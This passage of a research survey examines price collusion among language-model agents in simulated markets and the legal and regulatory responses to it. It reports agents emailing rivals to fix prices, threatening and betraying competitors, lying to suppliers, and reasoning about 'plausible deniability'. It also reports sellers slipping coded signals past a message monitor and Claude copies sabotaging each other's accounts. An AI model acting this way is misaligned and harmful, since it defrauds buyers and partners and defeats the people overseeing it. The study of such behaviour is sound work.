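Both versions of the 2023 prompt included statements that the game was not zero-sum and that the agents' goal was not to beat the other player. These statements therefore don't bias the comparison, but they may have helped the silent pairs reach 7, which would have left less for talk to add.

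### A market where buyers can refuse

In all the pricing markets so far, a formula stands in for the buyers, and a firm that charges a reasonable price always sells something. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, replaced the formula with language-model buyers that could bargain. Five sellers and five buyers traded lots of an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. A lot cost each seller 80 and was worth 100 to each buyer. Each round, sellers could post asking prices and buyers could post bids, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. If a bid of 94 met an ask of 92, the lot sold for 93. Each agent could trade at most one lot a round.

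The researchers ran ten sessions in which each seller could send one message a round to all the other sellers, and ten sessions without this channel. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers filled the first round with random bids between 80 and 85 and random asks between 95 and 100 to keep an unusual opening from influencing the rest of the session.

Sellers that could message one another asked for higher prices. Their asking prices stayed above 90 on average and became more similar as the session went on, while sellers without a channel did not price above 90 after the first ten rounds. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each seller's private reasoning from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination), and sellers with a channel scored higher. The grader didn't see the messages, but sellers that receive messages mention one another more when they plan, so some of the rise in the score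 may be a by-product of having a channel. The grader was very consistent when it scored the same reasoning ten times, but this doesn't establish that its grades are right.

The sellers' results did not improve in line with their asking prices. The table gives averages with 95 percent intervals. The last column is a rough estimate of how many of the 150 possible lots sold, calculated by dividing the sellers' total profit by the average margin over 80.

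| GPT-4.1 sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With messages | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 450.60 (380.92 to 521.33) | 43 |
| Silent | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | 612.82 (385.01 to 919.44) | 79 |

The trade price was 2.81 higher with messages and profit was about a quarter lower, but the intervals overlap for both measures. The safest reading is that the channel had no measurable effect on either.

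If a seller asks 97 and the best bid is 92, neither side earns anything that round, and they cannot make up the missed trade later because each agent can trade only one lot a round. By the estimate above, a seller with messages sold about nine lots in 30 rounds and a silent seller about sixteen. The sellers with messages held out together for a better price, and the buyers held out as well. At a price of 90.52, the sellers with messages would have needed to sell 58 lots between them to match the silent sellers' profit.

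The lost trades hurt buyers more than the higher price did. By the same rough estimate, buyers' total gains fell from about 980 to about 410. An investigator who looked only at transaction prices would have seen a 3 percent rise.

Even when they couldn't talk, these sellers earned less than the 1,500 they would have made if every lot had sold at 90. Agrawal and colleagues say that the sellers who talked got better at turning high asks into profit towards the end, so they might have caught up in a longer session.

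The benchmark of 90 is also less firm than the logit market's 1.47. Five sellers will each sell one lot for anything above 80, and five buyers will each buy one for anything below 100, so every price between 80 and 100 balances supply and demand. Agrawal and colleagues chose the midpoint. A trade at 92 therefore gives the seller slightly more of the gain than the buyer, which can happen through hard bargaining alone. The paper's evidence of collusion rests much more on the coordination and the similar asking prices than on whether trade prices were above or below 90.

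### Mixing GPT-4.1 and Claude

Agrawal and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every seller had the message channel, but the sellers' models varied. The five sellers ran either all on GPT-4.1, all on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or three on GPT-4.1 and two on Claude. The buyers ran on a mixture of the two models.

| Sellers (all with messages) | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
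|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4.1 | 91.44 | 602.57 | 53 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude | 89.37 | 638.31 | 68 |
| Five Claude | 88.63 | 536.31 | 62 |

Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asks to get a sale, and GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more. The mixed group earned the highest total profit while charging a little less than 90, which makes sense in a market where sellers lose money by holding out for a higher price. All of the intervals overlap, so the ranking could be due to chance.

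Five GPT-4.1 sellers with a message channel made a profit of 450.60 in the first experiment and 602.57 in the second, where the main difference was that some of the buyers ran on Claude. Changing the buyers affected the sellers' profit about as much as removing the channel did. In other sessions, oversight by a regulator and pressure from a chief executive each changed the trade price more than the channel did.

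### Messages that went with lower prices

*Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, by Neves and Bussmann of Brazil's competition authority, CADE, reuses the market of Han and colleagues, which has a competitive price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8. The study uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a model that the Brazilian company Maritaca AI trained with Portuguese in mind, with prompts in English and in Portuguese. The agents that could exchange messages were also told to explore prices actively, so the right comparison is with silent agents that had the same instruction.

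| Pair | Median prices, silent | Median prices, talking | Index, silent | Index, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 0.89 | −1.18 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 | 0.28 | −0.25 |

The collusion index in the last two columns comes from the mean profits that Neves and Bussmann report. All three pairs with a message channel earned less than they would have under competition. The Portuguese-speaking Gemini agents' prices fell furthest, from just above the monopoly price to well below the competitive price.

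Neves and Bussmann write in their text that Gemini did better in Portuguese than in English when the agents could talk. Their table contradicts that, and the sales figures in their appendix support the table. At prices of 4.95 and 5.44, the demand formula gives the first firm 954 sales, close to the appendix median of 951.

Each row shows a single run that the researchers picked as representative, so this is weak evidence that messages lower prices. It's better evidence that the rise from 7 to 8 in the GPT-4 simulations isn't a general rule. The length of the runs may have contributed to the lower prices. Neves and Bussmann give 400 rounds as the length of their basic simulation, and Han's talking pair was still raising its prices at that point. Neves and Bussmann also found that talking pairs took about 150 rounds to get above the competitive price, longer than silent pairs did.

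The English-language Gemini agents' messages suggest another explanation. In round 17, one agent asked whether the other had considered price collusion. The two agreed to raise prices by 5 to 10 cents in the next round, or by up to 15 cents if the firm explained itself afterwards. From round 25 on, they repeatedly returned to the subject and then backed away from it. One told the other that "explicit collusion isn't the goal", and in round 119 one warned that sharing pricing information might look like collusion. In the exchanges that Neves and Bussmann print, the agents agree on the size of the next price change but never on a target price.

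This resembles the indirect talk that did not help the human firms in Andres and colleagues' study. The agents avoided naming a price but kept discussing prices, which would expose a firm to legal risk without raising its profit. A later model with more training against illegal conduct might talk in the same way, or it might collude more skilfully. These comparisons include no model newer than GPT-4.1, so they don't show what a channel would add for GPT-5.2, the only model that reliably responded to a forced price cut when it had no channel.

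### A target, a promise and a way back

The clearest benefit of talking is that it gives people a price to aim for. Silent pairs of students never sold at 100 after the first few periods, and sold at 99 only 2 percent of the time, though both prices were allowed, simple and far more profitable than the 50 they averaged. With chat, somebody usually proposed 100 immediately, and in 14 of the 24 groups every firm charged it in the first talking period. In five other groups, the firms took turns charging 99 while the rest charged 100, an arrangement that would be very hard to reach through prices alone.

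The language-model evidence supports the same conclusion, but there is much less of it. GPT-4 agents moved from discussing a range to discussing an exact price as they approached 8, and Gemini agents that named only small steps made no progress. In the double auction, messages brought the sellers' asks closer together, but a shared target didn't help them when buyers refused to pay it. Nobody has yet varied the content of the messages while keeping the channel open. An experimenter could delete every number from the messages before delivering them. If prices then fell back to their level without messages, the agents' gain from talking would have come from naming a price.

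Messages could also give a seller a reason to expect that its rival will keep to the price. There is good evidence for this in people. Students who had agreed on a price mostly kept charging it after the chat closed, when they could no longer renew promises or make threats. Threats were rare even while the chat was open.

With GPT-4, prices also stayed high after the ban on messages. Trust may explain this, but so may the price history in the agents' prompts, which still contained hundreds of rounds in which both firms had charged high prices and earned good profits. Agents that had never exchanged messages might also have kept prices high given that history. Giving a new pair of agents the price history of a pair that had communicated, but no messages, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the new pair kept prices equally high, the promises would have mattered only for reaching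 those prices.

Talk can also repair an agreement after a firm breaks it. In the student groups, there were 19 cases where the whole group had charged 100 and then at least one firm cut to 99 without the others' agreement. In eight of those cases, the group kept the price from falling further. In one pair, the firm that had cheated apologised and offered to make things even by charging 100 next time while its rival charged 99.

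Firms seldom restored collusion once the price had dropped below 99. The chance of returning to 100 in the next period was 19 percent for pairs, 9 percent for groups of four and 1 percent for groups of eight. One group of eight held 100 for twelve periods until a single firm charged 99. The others threatened, accepted an apology and agreed to start again, but three firms undercut over the next two periods. Two members later charged zero as a punishment, but this had no effect, and the price averaged 38 for the remaining seven periods.

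For language-model agents, this is the least tested of the three. Han and colleagues believe that talk makes price wars less likely, and the Gemini agents agreed to explain any departure after the fact. Neither team forced a price cut in a market where agents could talk, or counted how often agents recovered from one. To test this, an experimenter could use Tran and Yu's method to make two copies of a running market, force the same price cut in both, close the message channel in one, and compare how long each pair of agents takes to return to its old price.

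## What do agents write to competitors when nobody tells them to collude?

In most experiments so far, the agent's only job was to choose a price or an output. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave over long periods without supervision, gives its agents a business to run and their competitors' email addresses, without suggesting what to write. Several agents have emailed competitors to propose fixing prices, and some of their private reasoning identified this as improper.

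### A vending machine and an inbox

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a vending machine in a year-long simulation, and its score is its final bank balance. It starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, bargain over costs, set prices and handle refund requests. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, and use a tool to report a competitor's unfair behavior.

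Price competition is harsher in the Arena than in the logit market. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so an agent that undercuts its rivals by a cent can take most of their sales.

The stakes are also different. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took part, agents were told that only the most profitable would keep operating after a year and the others would "be shut down", according to *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company.

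An agent with that goal is trying to improve its rank, and a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The agent does better by persuading its rivals to raise their prices and then undercutting them. One would therefore expect many proposals to raise prices but few lasting agreements.

### Five rounds in 2026

| Round | Agents | Agreements on price |
|---|---|---|
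| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
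| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

In February, Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the website Claude World. Futurism quotes the agent as saying, "My pricing coordination worked!" That claim is hard to check because no Arena round has a matching round without email. Agents without email might have reached similar prices by watching each other's machines.

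Opus 4.8 made agreements in May about prices and about who would sell what. In one run it accepted a proposal, raised its prices for core drinks by about 34 percent, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It frequently threatened competitors that left the agreed price. In an email that set out a reward-punishment strategy, Opus told one competitor that Opus and another seller had "far deeper reserves", asked the competitor to restore the old prices, and promised to keep Opus's prices there too.

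In the June round covered by Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 started every attempt at price collusion across five games but finished behind both of its rivals. In other business simulations run by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten, by Fisher's exact test.

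Part of the gap comes from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. The share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

The cartels disappeared in September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Opus 5 had colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 colluded in none of its four, a split that would occur by chance about once in 200 times if the two models had the same tendency to collude. Opus 5.5 also faced different competitors, but that can't explain why it repeatedly rejected collusion in its own reasoning. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without a cartel.

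All three models still lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. So its refusal to fix prices doesn't mean it deals honestly in general. It may have learned something specific about cartels. In Opus 4.8's runs, by contrast, Andon Labs found price-fixing but none of the deception of earlier Claude models.

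### The $2.15 floor

In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price agreement that it had proposed by email. The agents had machines side by side on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco, and all of them paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit in a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

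If every customer goes to the cheapest machine and tied sellers split the customers equally, three sellers at $2.15 each earn 0.65 / 3 ≈ $0.217 per customer. A seller that charges $2.14 while the other two stay at $2.15 earns $0.64, almost three times as much.

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, writes that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. The next day it emailed Sol and accused it of manipulation, but added that it wouldn't report Sol to head office, because the move was competitive rather than fraudulent. Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14. Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking their agreement, although Sol had broken it first. Management sent every agent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

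Matching Sol's price was far too weak a response to deter the cut. Sol gained about $0.42 per customer on the day it undercut the others. With all three sellers at $2.14, each earns $0.213 per customer, a third of a cent less than at $2.15. At that rate, Sol would take about 127 days to lose what it had gained in one day. If the others had dropped to cost instead, Sol would have lost its gain in two days.

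Sol's betrayal is the most quoted, but Opus 5 broke more agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports 11 broken truces for Opus 5 across all runs, two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 may also have made more truces, and without knowing how many each model made, we can't tell which was most likely to break one.

### What the agents knew

Andon Labs can read the reasoning that the models produce before they act. Before agreeing to the 34 percent price rise, Opus 4.8 considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion. It concluded that the simulation's rules did not forbid "tacit price coordination". The label was wrong because agreeing on a price by email is explicit collusion.

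In another run, Opus 4.8 turned down a joint price rise as "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused because it valued "ethics and integrity" more than the gains. Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 declined mostly because it feared the consequences. Such an agent might well agree to raise prices in a market like the July one, where management ignores every complaint.

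Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered offering a price-fixing deal to a rival called Owen. It reasoned that a deal could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

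One case falls between explicit and tacit collusion. Fable 5 answered a cartel invitation with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", as NeuronFeed quotes it. Privately, it reasoned that matching its competitors' higher prices instead of undercutting them would probably earn everyone the most. An investigator who read the emails would find a clear refusal, but customers could still pay cartel prices. Whether this was tacit collusion depends on how Fable 5 would have responded to a competitor's price cut, and its stated plan is weak evidence of that.

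Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but wouldn't commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to get it to. They speculate that its limits depend on how easily someone could detect the act. That explanation fits the private plan to match prices better than it fits the cartel proposals, which Fable 5 sent to competitors in writing.

### Thirteen models and an optional chat

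The Arena results come mostly from one company's models. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a 2025 experiment, covers more developers in a much smaller market. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded in eight rounds of sealed bids. Each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their bid and ask, so a bid of 93 and an ask of 70 gave a price of 81.50. The prompt described a messaging system similar to WhatsApp, told the agents that they could stay silent, and didn't suggest any topics.

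Sellers on every model tested used the chat to propose minimum prices. Some also took turns asking the lower price. One GPT-4o seller proposed asking 70 while another asked 71, then swapping in the next round. A Grok 4 seller told a competitor that couldn't trade profitably to sit out a round.

OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The table gives the share of games that scored at least 7.

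| Model | Share of games | Model | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% | Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% |
| o4-mini | 62% | Grok 3 Mini | 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | 57% | DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| o3 | 51% | GPT-4o | 23% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 47% | Grok 3 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | | |

Models that reason at length before answering tend to be near the top. DeepSeek R1, which does this, scored far higher than DeepSeek V3, which does not. The two Claude models and Grok 3 ran with reasoning switched off. Grok 3 Mini is an exception, with a share of only 30 percent despite high reasoning effort.

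The scores are only a rough guide to how serious a cartel is, though. In one game that o3 scored 10, a DeepSeek R1 seller with a cost of 65 proposed a price floor of 66, which is almost what a seller would ask just to avoid a loss. In another, which scored 9, a Claude Opus 4 seller with a cost of 6 urged the others to hold at 70 or more, a floor that could cost buyers far more.

The score also covers deals between buyers and sellers. In some games the researchers blocked messages between agents on the same side of the market, so sellers could write only to buyers. One DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 59 while it asked 11, for a trade at the midpoint, 35. Such an extreme bid and ask make it likely that the market will match the two. The buyer and seller get ahead of their rivals and defeat the purpose of a sealed auction, but a buyer who agrees to a price with a seller isn't the victim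 of a cartel. The judge still scored these games 9 or 10.

So the experiment is good evidence about what agents write and much weaker evidence about what buyers pay. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller reported that its group had pushed prices from 66 to 83, but the one restricted version blocked only part of the chat, so there are no silent games to compare that rise with. Agrawal and colleagues included silent sessions in their double auctions, and found that sellers who could communicate asked for higher prices but did not earn more.

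### Anthropic's pricing game

In August 2026, Anthropic published a set of experiments on groups of agents. Knudsen (2026) described the result as price cooperation and sabotage in the headline of a Norwegian news report, *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*. These were separate experiments, and only the one on price cooperation involved a market.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents competed on price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit and the same wholesale cost of 10. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent proposed both price restraint and market division in a single message, writing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offering to coordinate which niches each seller would cover.

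When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competition also produces identical prices when sellers have the same cost and buyers take the cheapest offer. Whether eight sellers with identical prices are competing hard depends on whether they charge 10.01 or 15. Anthropic gives no prices with or without the direct channels, so the comparison can't show how much those channels added.

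Anthropic attributes the collusion to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model with similar instructions make similar choices, even when they have many options. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their branch of a shared software project the same name. Similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, all the agents settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Similar pricing agents may therefore all keep a cartel's price or all undercut it in the same round.

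The sabotage took place in a software project in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first, but they soon began disabling one another's accounts and running scripts that shut down the others' work. Some later apologised and agreed on a truce, as the copies of Claude Mythos 5 did in 98 percent of 120 runs.

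That ability to end a conflict by message is useful among colleagues who share a server, but competition law forbids rival sellers from using it to stop competing on price. An agent that has learned to calm conflicts could carry the habit into a market, where buyers depend on price competition. Nobody has yet tested whether models that make truces more readily on shared servers also form more cartels in markets.

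### Would they write this to real competitors?

These agents had unusually blunt goals. Few shop owners would threaten to shut an agent down for finishing behind its rivals. In the bidding experiment, the prompts told each agent that it was "solely" an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which gave it a reason to leave legal questions to others. Repeating the experiments in the same markets with an ordinary instruction, such as "run this shop well", would show how many of the proposals depend on the pressure in the prompts.

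Many of the agents also knew or suspected that the market wasn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, and Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in one. An agent that believes nobody can get hurt may collude more than it would in a real shop, or it may collude less if it thinks the simulation is a test of its conduct. So Opus 5.5's thirty refusals don't guarantee that it would refuse with real customers.

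Real businesses would remove some of this doubt. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, AI agents invent their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. One business sells funeral programs at short notice, and another is called Santa Picked Up. Agents in such different trades share few customers, so they would have little reason to fix prices with each other.

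## What happens when collusion is forbidden by instruction, penalty or law?

The vending agents fixed prices in a simulation whose rules did not forbid it, as one agent noted. A firm can forbid collusion in its agent's prompt. A regulator can monitor the market and fine firms that seem to collude, or take them to court. Researchers have tested prohibitions and fines on language-model agents, with results that at first look contradictory. The main legal cases concern older pricing software, but American prosecutors have begun to explain how they would treat a language model.

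### An instruction that sent prices to cost

Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. They don't print the exact instruction. They ran each pairing five times in the two-firm logit market, where the competitive price is 1.47.

| Pair of GPT-5-mini agents | Price without the instruction | Price with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
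| Both short-sighted | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Both patient, one blind to the rival's prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |

Two patient agents went from charging more than a monopolist would to charging 1.04, which is four cents above cost and below the competitive price. At that price, each seller earns about 0.022 per potential buyer, a tenth of the competitive profit. Buyer surplus is about 1.13 per person, compared with 0.72 at the competitive price.

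GPT-5-mini agents had already set almost the same price when the prompt gave them a discount factor of 0. The model seems to treat both instructions as a cue to price as low as possible. Only the pair with unequal information ended near the competitive price, perhaps because the seller without price data could not follow its rival's price down.

Few firms would choose to give up nine-tenths of their competitive profit. Keppo and colleagues similarly argue that firms may have no reason to add such an instruction, and that a regulator would struggle to check whether they had.

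### A ban on dividing the market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a longer prohibition in the market of Lin and colleagues, where two firms choose how much to make of two products and each makes one of them more cheaply. They ran 90 markets without rules and another 90 in which every prompt included a notice that banned coordinating output with competitors, specialising in some products while leaving others to the rival, and holding back production to raise prices. The notice told each firm to maximise its own profit independently and warned of possible monitoring, but a firm that ignored it faced no consequences.

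In another 90 markets, a program checked output every round for signs of collusion, mainly high concentration, specialisation and firms changing output in step. A firm that triggered the program got a warning first. If the pattern continued, the firm lost 35 percent of its profit for the round, then 75 percent, then all of it, and the program could shut it out of the market for several rounds. Two clean rounds earned a credit towards a lower fine. Every round, both firms read a notice with their current status and advice to spread production across the products.

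The table gives average grades on the team's 0-to-4 scale of market division.

| Firms | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two different models | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of runs graded severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |

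The ban alone made almost no difference, while monitoring and fines lowered the grade for every model and every pair. GPT-5 Mini firms specialised more under the ban than without it, but the rise of 0.67 over 15 runs could be chance because grades vary by about one point between runs.

The size of the fines explains why they worked. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if the chance of detection times the expected loss at least equals the gain. Dividing the products completely raises a firm's profit by 356 a round, from 1,444 to 1,800. The lowest fine is 35 percent of 1,800, or 630, which leaves the firm with less than it would earn by competing. Even that fine deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least 57 percent of rounds. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, at around round 5 on average, and imposed 427 fines in all.

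But the firms in those runs also received better instructions. A notice each round told them to diversify, whereas the ban told them what not to do. Runs with the same notices but no fines would show how much of the fall was due to the fines.

### Why one ban worked and the other didn't

Both teams tested GPT-5-mini, so a difference in models doesn't explain why their results differ. The model obeyed an instruction not to collude in one market and apparently ignored it in the other.

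In a pricing market, an agent can easily see how to comply, because a low price never looks like collusion. The Cournot ban is harder to follow because each firm's costs already give it a reason to concentrate on one product, so it may not treat this as collusion. Two parts of the ban can also conflict, since a firm that makes more of its cheaper product to avoid restricting output becomes more specialised.

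The grade would then classify obedience as collusion. In most of the early runs by Lin and colleagues, the firms specialised almost completely, yet prices were below the competitive level. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' thresholds would classify this as severe market division, because the firms were more than three times as specialised as competition predicts.

The experiment shows that the ban didn't stop firms from specialising, but the paper reports no prices or consumer surplus, so it doesn't show whether buyers kept paying too much. The result for fines has the same weakness, because the program punished concentration and specialisation, which are also what the grade measures. The firms' total profit fell by 4 percent under the ban and by 16 percent under the fines, partly because the firms had to pay them.

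### A warning, hidden damages and a third seller

Garra compared three remedies in the pricing market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents and Fish and colleagues' two instructions, P1 and P2. Garra ran each combination seven times.

The mildest remedy added two sentences to the prompt, telling agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices.

In another remedy, a program deducted damages from the profit that the agents saw. It estimated a chance of detection, which rose with the average price over the last 25 periods and with any recent increase. It also kept a running total for each firm, which shrank by a tenth each period and grew by 15 percent of the firm's new overcharge, meaning the units sold times the amount charged above the competitive price. Each period the program multiplied the total by the chance of detection and subtracted the result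 from the firm's profit. Garra based this on Harrington's work on cartels that fear detection. The agents never learned that the program existed.

The last remedy added a third seller that drew its price at random each period, between 1.43 and 1.52.

| Remedy | Price under P1 | Price under P2 | P1 runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
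| Hidden damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price is 1.47 in the first three rows and 1.39 in the last, because a third seller lowers it.

The warning roughly halved the P1 agents' premium over the competitive price. With either the warning or the damages, the gap between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant, but seven runs could reliably detect only a large gap.

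The damages lowered prices more than their size would suggest. Two firms that hold the monopoly price of 1.92 each earn 33.75 a period and eventually lose about 16.3 of it to the deduction, which leaves 17.4, less than the competitive profit of 22.3. At a price of 1.65, the deduction is only about 2 and each firm keeps 26.9. Two firms that understood the rule would settle near 1.65, but the P1 agents ended at 1.51. One possible reason is that a price rise increases the deduction straight away, so an agent that tests a higher price earns a disappointing profit and lowers its price again.

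This remedy also requires information that regulators rarely have. Garra could calculate an overcharge because he knew the demand formula and the firms' costs.

The random seller lowered prices the most, though it didn't try to undercut anybody. It may have helped because the other agents can't lead its prices upward. In one of the DeepSeek experiments, adding a third language-model agent raised prices instead, and the three sellers settled on the monopoly price. But somebody has to run the random seller as a real business, and Garra considers this less practical than changing firms' incentives.

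### An overseer and a demanding boss

Agrawal and colleagues tested monitoring in their double auction, where five GPT-4.1 sellers could message one another. In the oversight condition, the prompt warned sellers that the exchange was watching their messages and would revoke the trading licence of anyone who colluded. Another language model read the messages each round and graded them from 1 to 4. If it gave a 4, every seller had to keep its messages to five characters or fewer for the rest of the session.

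In other sessions, a note from the chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades and would "decommission" sellers that didn't keep healthy margins. Some sessions combined the note with oversight. The last column shows sales estimated, as before, from total profit and the average margin.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
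|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.52 | 450.60 | 43 |
| Oversight | 86.24 | 364.69 | 58 |
| Pressure for profit | 96.26 | 377.81 | 23 |
| Both | 96.16 | 449.89 | 28 |

Oversight lowered prices to about the level of sellers with no communication channel, whose prices averaged 87.71, probably because five-character messages leave little room for a plan. Some sellers still tried to coordinate by sending a tilde or a downward arrow, which Agrawal and colleagues interpret as signals to hold or lower their asks.

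Pressure for profit raised prices by almost six dollars, and adding oversight made no difference. The boss judged the sellers by their prices and the overseer judged them by their messages, so a seller could satisfy both by asking 97 and saying nothing suspicious. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the sellers put satisfying the boss ahead of avoiding punishment, but the sellers didn't have to choose between the two. The pressure also gave each seller a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others did. The company didn't get richer, since the sellers met the target by selling about half as many lots.

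### Why messages are evidence and prices seldom are

Cartel law has a gap similar to the overseer's. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, not high prices themselves. Two petrol stations that read each other's signs and keep their prices high don't violate it unless they agreed to do so. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't proceed on parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy, but must allege facts that suggest an agreement.

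Part of the reason is practical. A court can order rivals to stop meeting, but it can hardly order a seller to ignore a competitor's posted prices. Identical prices are also hard to interpret, because the sellers may have agreed on them, may be following one another, or may have the same costs. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know costs and demand. An investigator can understand an email proposing a price floor of $2.15 without that information, because it includes the price, the parties and the date, and the replies show who accepted.

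In European law, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The EU's Court of Justice applies the term when firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, even if they never reach an agreement. A single exchange of pricing plans can be enough. But the court requires some direct or indirect contact, and it allows each firm to adapt to what its rivals visibly do. In its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else can plausibly explain them.

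If the law treats agents' messages as the firms' own, firms whose agents wrote the vending-machine emails would therefore risk liability in both places. Firms running pairs of GPT-4 agents that don't communicate would probably avoid liability in both, even though their customers might pay more.

### When rivals share a vendor

Rivals can also reach an agreement through a vendor they share. American lawyers compare such a scheme to a wheel. The vendor is the hub, its contract with each rival is a spoke, and an agreement among the rivals is the rim. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called the rim the "hinge" of these cases in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. Without a rim, courts judge each contract separately and weigh its harms against its benefits. If there is a rim, the rivals have formed a cartel, which is illegal per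 se, meaning without any such weighing, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

Courts have split on what plaintiffs must show. In December 2024 a federal court in Seattle let a price-fixing claim over Yardi's rental software proceed. Courts dismissed two similar cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that the Justice Department argued in a March 2025 health insurance case that rivals sharing one pricing algorithm can fall under the per se rule even if they don't all use it identically.

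The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and expanded the case in January 2025, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, without a trial or an admission (U.S. Department of Justice, *Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May that a judge had approved the settlement.

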